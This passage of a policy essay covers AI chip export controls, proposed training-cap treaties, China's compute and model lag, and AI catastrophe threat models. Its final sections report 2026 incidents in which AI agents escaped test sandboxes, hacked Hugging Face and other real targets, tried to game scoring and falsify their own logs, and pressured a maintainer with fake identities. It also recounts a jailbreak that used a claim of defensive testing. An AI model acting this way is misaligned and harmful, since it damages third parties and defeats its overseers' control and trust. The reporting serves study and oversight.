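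The directive combined the two designs differently, since no compute threshold triggered it. Commerce reacted to what a model could do, as a safety regulator would, but wrote the remedy in the terms of export law, which distinguishes people by nationality. That distinction was poorly suited to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the unrepaired model while a Japanese hospital lost access. The filter that ended the dispute applies to all users alike. Just Security suggests that, without a broader set of AI safety rules, one-off private letters may be the only tool Commerce has.

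The episode may also have undermined the letter's stated aim. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that access to American models is now a privilege that Washington can withdraw within days. They advise other countries to negotiate guarantees, build the capacity to run models themselves, and keep published models in reserve. Chinese companies now lead in publishing models, so an ally that keeps such a reserve may come to depend on the rival that the directive was meant to hold back.

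### Limits for members, denial for outsiders

The American measures did not restrict the country's own training runs. Under several proposals, countries would instead first accept rules for their own developers and then deny chips to states that refused those rules.

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the cap of 10^24 FLOP would bind American and Chinese developers too, and members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed outside. The draft lists the loss of America's technological lead among the treaty's disadvantages. This is strong evidence that the plan denies chips to outsiders to keep them from exceeding the cap, because a government that mainly wanted to stay ahead of China would not offer China a treaty that gives up the lead.

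The United States and China would form the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and other powerful states would join it as needed. A country such as India would have the same cap as other members but less say over changing it. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that it reflects where AI development happens and would keep decisions fast.

Belfield's plan has no fixed cap on training. Belfield describes four institutions that support one another:

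- national rules for frontier developers, perhaps growing into approval before large training runs
- an International AI Agency that would set common safeguards and inspect compliance
- a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any state the agency had not found compliant
- a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together with companies.

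The third institution would put pressure on states by controlling their access to chips. A state that tried to attract developers with light regulation, which Belfield compares to a tax haven, could not get the chips those developers need. It could regain access by adopting the safeguards and passing inspection. Belfield thinks the chip-producing countries would cooperate because they would not want other states to undercut their rules, or an unsafe model trained elsewhere to harm them.

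Belfield also argues that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is out of date within a few years. That is true while the frontier keeps moving, as it would under Belfield's plan. It is much less true under a fixed cap like that of Scher and colleagues, which old chips can break as well as new ones. Barnett warns that governments expecting a prohibition might hoard chips beforehand to break it. Barnett thinks members could manage a few holdouts through economic pressure or the threat of force, but that tracking would become infeasible if those countries had enough untracked chips. Denying access to chips would therefore have to begin earlier under a stricter limit.

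The American bill to ban superintelligence is vaguer about other countries. The summary by Sanders and Casar mentions export controls as one means of preventing superintelligence abroad, but it does not name the countries that would lose access to chips or explain how they could regain it. An administration could apply the controls to every country without its own ban, or only to China.

Sanders's earlier bill to stop the building of data centres, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is far more definite. It would prohibit exports of chips and computers for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI work elsewhere, to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American moratorium. It names no country, so Britain and China would face the same test. The test would be extremely hard to pass, because the laws must provide for government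 review of AI products before release, protection against job losses, no increase in electricity bills, and union jobs at new data centres. Since the export ban would enforce a whole political programme, of which preventing a catastrophe is one part, a country that had made AI quite safe could still be refused chips over its labour law.

### Equal and unequal duties

Two weapons treaties show what difference it makes whether the leading states bind themselves. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons and promise to negotiate towards disarmament, while all other members promise never to acquire them. Article III, on which Belfield models the Secure Chips Agreement, forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless international safeguards apply.

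The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires every member to destroy its chemical weapons, including the United States and Russia, which had the largest stocks. Members may not sell the most tightly controlled chemicals to states outside the treaty. Both treaties therefore combine a rule for members with denial to outsiders, but only the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the strongest members to give up what they deny to others.

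| Regime | What the leading countries' own developers or armed forces must accept | Whom it denies | How a state gains access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | No limit on training | D:5 countries and Macau, with quotas for most others | Assurances or approved operators, but no route for D:5 countries |
| Scher and colleagues | The same training cap as everyone | States that stay outside | Join and accept monitoring |
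| Belfield | Safeguards and inspections | States that the agency finds non-compliant | Adopt the safeguards and pass inspection |
| Data-centre moratorium bill | No new AI data centres until Congress passes certain laws | Countries without comparable laws | Pass such laws |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five states keep their weapons and promise to negotiate disarmament | States without nuclear weapons that refuse safeguards on the goods | Accept safeguards |
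| Chemical Weapons Convention | The same ban as everyone | States outside, for listed chemicals | Join |

The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues is closer to the chemical convention, but members could keep using models they had trained above the cap before the cap took effect. Most of those models belong to American and Chinese companies, so the treaty would let the leaders keep their existing advantage while stopping them from adding to it.

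Like the nuclear treaty, the Diffusion Rule put countries in unequal classes, but it was not negotiated with them. Non-nuclear states joined the treaty voluntarily and got promises in return, whereas the US government assigned Poland its quota and could change it the following year. That helps explain why partners protested, although a unilateral rule has the advantage of not requiring negotiation.

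Belfield expects critics to say that the Secure Chips Agreement, like the nuclear treaty, unfairly divides states into those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it. Large chip importers without strong rules of their own, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, would have the most to complain about. The plan is fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because a state that met the agency's safeguards could buy chips and train frontier models itself. The nuclear treaty lets only five countries keep nuclear weapons, however well the others behave.

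How far that holds in practice would depend on how China is treated. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, and the fourth institution would have those same allies building frontier AI together. Belfield defends this on the grounds that China is already cut off from advanced chips and the agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access. If the allies supplied the chips once China accepted inspectors and met every safeguard, they would be using the denial of chips to make AI safer, but if they still refused, the safeguards would have served mainly to justify keeping a rival behind.

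## Have controls on China kept it short of compute?

American controls have probably kept China short of AI chips, but its best models are only months behind American ones. Strategic denial aims to keep a rival behind, so its success depends on how far China trails, both in chips and in the models its companies train on them. The controls may not explain the whole gap, because Chinese companies also have smaller budgets and Beijing itself has limited imports of American chips.

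### China's share of the world's chips

At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies, and their share had been falling. Epoch AI added up the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China had bought and got about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, out of 20.2 million worldwide. This total excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

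A second method, which combines customs records with data on domestic production, gives China a higher share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses it to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The first method's figure for China rises to about 9% if we add Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to the 1.1 million.

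ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two totals that colleagues worked out separately. One added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and Chinese use of Western cloud services, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need, and got 2.8 million. By its author's own admission, the second estimate involved a lot of guessing, and both totals could be wrong in ways that cancel out. Even if both are right, they don't show that China has enough chips, since developers can only run the workloads they have chips for.

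China can't yet make up the difference at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its newest, the Ascend 950DT, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's expected output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much compute. The real gap is probably wider, because Huawei's software makes poorer use of the hardware.

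Much of Huawei's output also depends on foreign parts. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before American controls on it took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the year's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind that Chinese firms can already make in volume. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

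A country with a small share of the world's AI compute can still carry out some very large training runs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks.

### How far behind the models are

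Since 2023, the leading model on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests, has always been American. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

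A lag of months may sound too short for a country with so few chips, but it is roughly what the shortage would predict. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China by Epoch AI's customs estimate. By the earlier formula for delay, with D as the halving time in months, a rival with a seventh of the compute should trail by

D × log2(7) ≈ 2.8 × D

That is ten months at Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress (D = 3.6), six months at the fastest rate in the earlier table and two years at the slowest. The calculation assumes that both countries spend the same share of their compute on their best models and that China's stock of chips doesn't grow. It is too crude to show that the controls caused the lag, but a lag of seven months doesn't show that they failed either.

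Some analysts think the gap between Chinese and American AI has almost closed. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and trailed only the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only five weeks before K3. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, whose report on the subject is titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

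The British and American governments found a much larger gap when they tested K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests. The first gave models 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and scored how far they got in turning each flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, the previous best model with published weights, scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, which the most capable models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

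In the second test, models had to break into and cross a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so an attacker using the public versions would get less help. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no defenders, and the results are preliminary and cover a small set of tests. Still, the results show that a model can come close to the leading models on general tests while being far behind in a field that matters to armies and intelligence services.

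That gap is probably shrinking too. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at cyber tasks in June 2026, was about as good at them as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports a British government analysis that found the cyber gap between open and closed models had narrowed during the year.

By late November, opinion had shifted again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

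### Diverted chips

China would have had even less compute if the controls had worked as written. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

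Epoch AI estimated the amount of compute smuggled into China in two ways. On the export side, it added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the amount each one probably sells. The first method gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second gave 700,000.

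The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, and a ChinaTalk analyst had estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. These estimates roughly agree with Epoch AI's, but the three are not fully independent, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the think tank's method. Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such records can disagree for innocent reasons, but Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling worth more than $3 billion.

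Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, may account for a large part of the total. Bloomberg, whose reporting Epoch AI draws on, found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since its founding in 2023. Nvidia counted about 86,000 in the company's data centres. The missing 50,000 were mostly newer, faster models, so they amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of the total for Epoch AI's list of alleged cases. Nobody has shown publicly where they went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

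In another case, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how the men allegedly prepared for an inspection by replacing servers already sent to China with dummies bearing serial-number stickers, and how one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The paper argues that BIS has too little money and outdated technology for the checks it needs to do. It suggests measuring how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers nearby, which would show roughly where the chip is without a visit.

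### Rented chips

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available for anyone to rent. Chinese customers use only part of that capacity.

A very rough estimate is that Chinese companies use about 900,000 H100-equivalents in foreign data centres. This is ChinaTalk's total of 2.7 million, which includes Western cloud services, minus the 1.1 million that Chinese companies own and the 660,000 that were smuggled. The three numbers come from different analysts with different assumptions, so the true figure could easily be half or double that. If the estimate is anywhere near right, it is about as much compute as Huawei will produce in 2026. Most of this use was legal until BIS restricted it in November 2026, so it shows a gap in the rules more than a failure to enforce them.

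### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Developers everywhere do indeed use it, and it isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way.

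People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, also reports analysts' view that it isn't the only explanation, and emphasises how efficiently Chinese developers use the compute they have. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that Anthropic blames unauthorised distillation for how quickly its Chinese rivals are catching up and wants tighter export controls. Anthropic competes with those rivals for customers, so it has a commercial reason to say this.

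The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 tests well in general but poorly at exploiting software flaws. The public versions of American models have safeguards against such work, so anyone copying their answers would collect few good examples of it. But Moonshot may also have used its limited compute for the coding and office work that its customers pay for.

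No one has measured the effect of distillation in months or in chips. To do that, a researcher would need to train the same model with and without the answers from American models, and only the Chinese companies could run that experiment at full scale.

### What China would have bought anyway

The figures so far compare China with the United States. To judge the controls, we would need to compare China's compute with what it would have if it could buy any chip. Nobody can observe that, so researchers can only look for signs of what China would do in that case.

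Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes China's shortage of compute to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. So even without export controls, China would probably have had much less compute than the United States.

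However, black-market chips sell for up to twice the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and one dealer resold $50 million worth of chips for $103 million. Buyers would hardly pay that much if they could get enough compute legally. Chinese companies also spent almost $18 billion on the weaker H20 chip before the US government restricted it. The controls therefore do hold Chinese companies back, although the prices don't show by how much.

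Some of China's recent shortage is its own choice. When the United States allowed H20 sales again, China restricted imports of the chip. Nvidia's sales of the faster H200 have also stalled while Beijing promotes Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). But Beijing may have made that choice because Washington had shown it could cut off the supply at any time, in which case the controls still caused the shortage indirectly.

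The controls could have had a large effect. If Chinese companies had bought three million H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, they would have nearly quadrupled the 1.1 million H100-equivalents they owned at the end of 2025. By the formula above, four times the compute corresponds to 2 × D, or about seven months at Epoch AI's best guess, which is as long as the average lag. But nobody knows whether those companies had the money or the customers for three million chips.

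tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, approach the problem by dividing China's AI capabilities into two parts. The homegrown part comes from Chinese chips, talent and data. The other part comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. They think distillation deserves the most attention because its influence is plausibly large and it is relatively easy to stop. This division is useful because the homegrown part would survive perfect enforcement and the American part wouldn't. So far, though, it gives us a list of what to measure and no measurements.

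### A lead for America or a market for Huawei

Critics of the controls argue that they gave Huawei a captive market, which it could never have won from Nvidia in open competition. Huawei reportedly expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Its software may also improve, because Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to get Huawei's working and will find the faults as they do. The memory maker CXMT is expanding quickly, and analysts expect it to devote 20 times as much factory capacity to high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as at the end of 2025. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham examines this claim and others in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

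McGuire, the former State Department official who criticised the 2026 guidance, takes the opposite view in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, arguing that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Epoch AI's forecast supports the claim about Huawei. On paper, Huawei's newest chip is about seven times slower than Nvidia's best, and Epoch AI expects the difference to reach 17.5 times in 2027. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12–18% of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

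Both sides are partly right because the controls have opposing effects. When the US withholds chips, Huawei gains customers and revenue. But the US also withholds advanced lithography machines and memory, so Huawei can't make enough good chips to serve those customers, and its share of the world's compute stays tiny. Without those machines, China's best chip factories will probably be unable to match even the density of today's leading chips before 2030. For now the limit on Huawei's production is clearly the stronger effect, and the controls on equipment and memory seem to do more lasting good for the American lead than the ones on finished chips.

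DeepSeek's experience fits this. It tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand to help, and then went back to Nvidia's chips.

The lead is much less secure in models than in chips. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies hold a commanding lead and one in which China is close to the frontier, and argues that tighter controls and action against distillation would determine which one happens. This may overstate the effect of policy, since China is already fairly close to the frontier after four years of controls.

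The next two years should provide better evidence, because China is losing several of its outside sources. Its stockpile of foreign memory is running out, and data centres abroad have until February 2027 to get a licence for their existing Chinese customers. If Chinese models then fall a year or more behind, they had relied on leaks in the controls, and the controls work when the US government enforces them. If the lag stays at around seven months, Chinese developers need American chips and model answers less than the US government believes.

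If Huawei reaches well over 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, or if a Chinese company trains a model near the frontier entirely on Chinese-made chips, the critics will have a much stronger case. Black-market chip prices should fall towards normal prices if Huawei's chips become a real substitute, and stay high if Chinese companies still can't get what they need.

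## Does the danger of a frontier model depend on who trains it?

Keeping Chinese developers several months behind makes a catastrophe less likely mainly if their models would be more dangerous than American ones. People who worry about AI catastrophes disagree about whether they would be. Some think nobody knows how to control a very capable system, so it hardly matters who builds it. Others think it matters a great deal, because developers differ in how careful they are, how well they guard their models and what they want AI for. Still others think any single company or government in control of such a system would be dangerous, including their own.

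### If nobody can control the system

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think nobody is close to aligning a superintelligence, and the title of their 2025 book states their conclusion: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their colleagues Barnett and Scher argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that developers are on course to build such a system with little understanding of how it works and no reliable way to steer it.

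The argument starts with the premise that developers train a model by rewarding good results and can't directly choose its goals or inspect them afterwards. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, so a system that ended up with the wrong goals would have a reason to take control from people. If it were far more capable than people, it would probably succeed. None of these steps depends on the developer's nationality or motives, so a well-meaning company and a ruthless one that use the same methods would run much the same risk.

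Who trains the model could still matter, because a careful developer might notice the danger and stop. Barnett and Scher would reply that it could take decades of research before anyone had good grounds to continue, and that no company can wait that long while its competitors carry on.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that alignment is so hard. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. They list five ways that developing it could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm: a misaligned system takes over, somebody uses an obedient system to dominate the world, a state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, rapid changes pile up until society breaks down, or people gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control. These rest on different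 assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest.

Suppose each of the five risks has a 5% chance of occurring, independently of the others. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If a race doubles each chance to 10%, the total rises to 41%. Someone who dismisses one of the five risks would still get 34%. These percentages are invented, but they show why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race is bad even for the country that wins it.

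### The case for a careful leader

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, have argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead, partly by blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips. The fear is that AGI would give whoever builds it first a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead big enough to dominate everyone else. A dictatorship with that lead could make its rule permanent and worldwide.

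Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, also in 2024. He wrote that the free world's survival was at stake. He also argued that a comfortable lead would help with safety, because the leader could give up part of it to work on alignment at the critical moment, while a country only weeks ahead would have too little margin to do so.

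Another argument is that careful developers have to be at the frontier to do useful safety work. Researchers may not learn much about aligning a very capable system by studying weaker ones, and they may need capable systems to do some of the research. On this view, a cautious developer that slowed down would mostly leave the problem to less cautious ones.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang were more worried about terrorists. They proposed that states track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, and guard model weights against theft. Their plan distinguishes states from rogue groups, so it could treat both the United States and China as acceptable holders of chips and model weights.

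### The danger of any single holder

People who fear concentrated power accept that the danger depends on who holds the model, but they doubt that anyone can be trusted with it. Alignment doesn't help with this problem and may make it worse. An AI system that reliably obeys its owner removes the risk of an AI takeover but gives the owner an army of workers, hackers and perhaps soldiers who never refuse an order.

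A democracy has elections, courts and a free press to restrain whoever controls a frontier model. But those restraints work partly because leaders need the cooperation of many people, and a leader with enough obedient AI might need far fewer. A government that builds a model under one president may also hand it to a successor with very different views, whom nobody can vet in advance.

### Danger by danger

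Barnett and Scher rated how much of each danger would remain under four ways of governing AI. They use "lock-in" to mean a lasting bad outcome, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| A US government project that aims for global control of AI | High | Low | High | High |
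| Rival states holding each other back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| An international halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These are the judgements of two people who favour the halt, but the first two rows are informative because they differ mainly in who develops AI. In their view, moving from many companies to one American project reduces the risk of misuse from high to low, since fewer people can access the models. The risk of losing control stays the same, and the risks of war and lock-in increase.

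Who trains a model matters least for the risk of losing control of it. If alignment methods fail, they fail for every developer, and the damage doesn't stay with the one that caused it. Still, a developer can improve the odds somewhat by testing a model before using it internally, monitoring what it does, and being willing to delay a release. How much these habits help depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Gradual loss of control comes from competition among many companies that each hand a bit more work to AI, so replacing one of them with a more careful one would change little.

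A developer's policies matter a lot for the danger that outsiders will misuse its model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts AI risks partly by whether somebody intends the harm. The remedies it lists for intended harm include checking customers' identities, detecting malicious use and securing the model. Only the developer, or whoever runs the model for it, can do most of these, and a developer that publishes the weights gives up the first two.

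The developer's nationality is a poor guide to a model's danger, however. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude, an American model, after telling it that it was doing defensive security testing. It did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. It broke into only a few of the targets, and it invented some of its results, so the operators had to check them. On the other hand, Anthropic noticed the campaign because the attackers were using its service. It could not have done so if they had downloaded the weights and run the model on their own computers.

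Who trains a model matters most when the risk is misuse by the developer, because the danger then depends on what the developer wants and who can stop it. Nationality is some evidence about both, since a company in a country with independent courts is easier to restrain than one that must answer to a ruling party. But both can also differ between two American companies, or between an American company and the American government.

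If a state seemed about to gain a decisive advantage in AI, its rivals would have a reason to attack first, whatever its intentions, because it could not credibly promise to leave them alone. So the danger depends more on the relationship between the states than on the character of either. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that states cannot count AI capability the way they can count missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. A country that was losing ground might also hand nuclear decisions to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which automated part of the launch decision, is a precedent.

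Some analysts think these fears are exaggerated. James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect submarines and mobile missiles even against a superintelligence. But a frightened government might strike even if its fears were mistaken.

### How much developers differ

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, has a panel of experts grade AI companies on safety. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. Two other American companies, Meta and xAI, scored in the D range, as did China's DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves, which probably favours those that write a lot of policy documents, and all of these companies have released new models since. Taken at face value,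 the grades show the biggest gap between three American companies and the rest, rather than between the United States and China.

The models' safeguards differ too. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot warns in its release notes that the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, and advises customers to set explicit limits. The warning is honest, but it leaves much of the safety work to customers.

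The clearest difference is in who publishes model weights. Chinese companies now lead, although American ones, especially Meta, started the practice. Developers can try to make a published model safe by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this method on published protein models and found in October 2026 that it worked, but that fine-tuning, which is further training that anyone with the weights can do, might undo its effect.

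Publishing model weights also has security benefits. In July 2026 the software company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, to help defend itself against an attack by AI agents, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. The attacking agents came from OpenAI. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison concludes from the attack that unequal access to the best models makes it harder to secure everyone's software.

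How well a restricted release works also depends on the company's security. Tom's Hardware reports that a worker at an Anthropic contractor got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model without permission and let colleagues use it.

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, three leading American developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and a British government institute reported similar attempts by American models. Nobody had told the models to attack these targets.

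OpenAI's case was the largest. In July it was testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. It ran the tests on computers it thought were isolated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got onto the internet, set up a shared message board and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the exercises they discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

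METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 that took part in the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored so that the agents could fool the scoring. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and then joined in. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts METR checked. The effort to fool the scoring was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to fool.

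OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what it meant. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

Anthropic searched its own records after that and eventually found four incidents, each in a hacking exercise built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used what it obtained from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional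 target.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Its later experiments undermined that explanation. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and edited the evidence so that the target looked more real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. An internal research model stopped when it worked out that its targets were real, but it carried on in most reruns, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

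In August, Meta said its own AI had also hacked into a third-party service, and blamed a mistake by its evaluation partner (Moon, 2026, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*).

The British incident happened at AISI itself, which tested seven models between 25 and 28 July with internet access on and misuse filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to Constellation Research. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes one case in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

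### What the incidents say about identity

These incidents are strong evidence against one simple version of the "yes" answer, that models are safe if a respected American company trains them. Anthropic talks about safety more than almost any other developer, yet its model took most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's test, and the company's checks before release had not revealed this behaviour. OpenAI could not keep its own agents inside their test computers. Both failures happened even though neither company intended them.

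The incidents can't show that American models are worse than Chinese ones, or just as bad. We know about them because the companies searched their records and published what they found. Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts. A company that never searched would have no such incidents to report. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of smaller incidents across all the major AI companies, but these too are only the ones somebody noticed. Nobody has put the leading Chinese and American models through the same test for this kind of behaviour.

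The conditions were also unusual, because the models were given hacking tasks, some of which had no solution, and their filters were off. Cyber Daily reports that AISI thought the impossible tasks had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to hide evidence. These were not attempts to seize power, and ordinary users would rarely run a model under such conditions.

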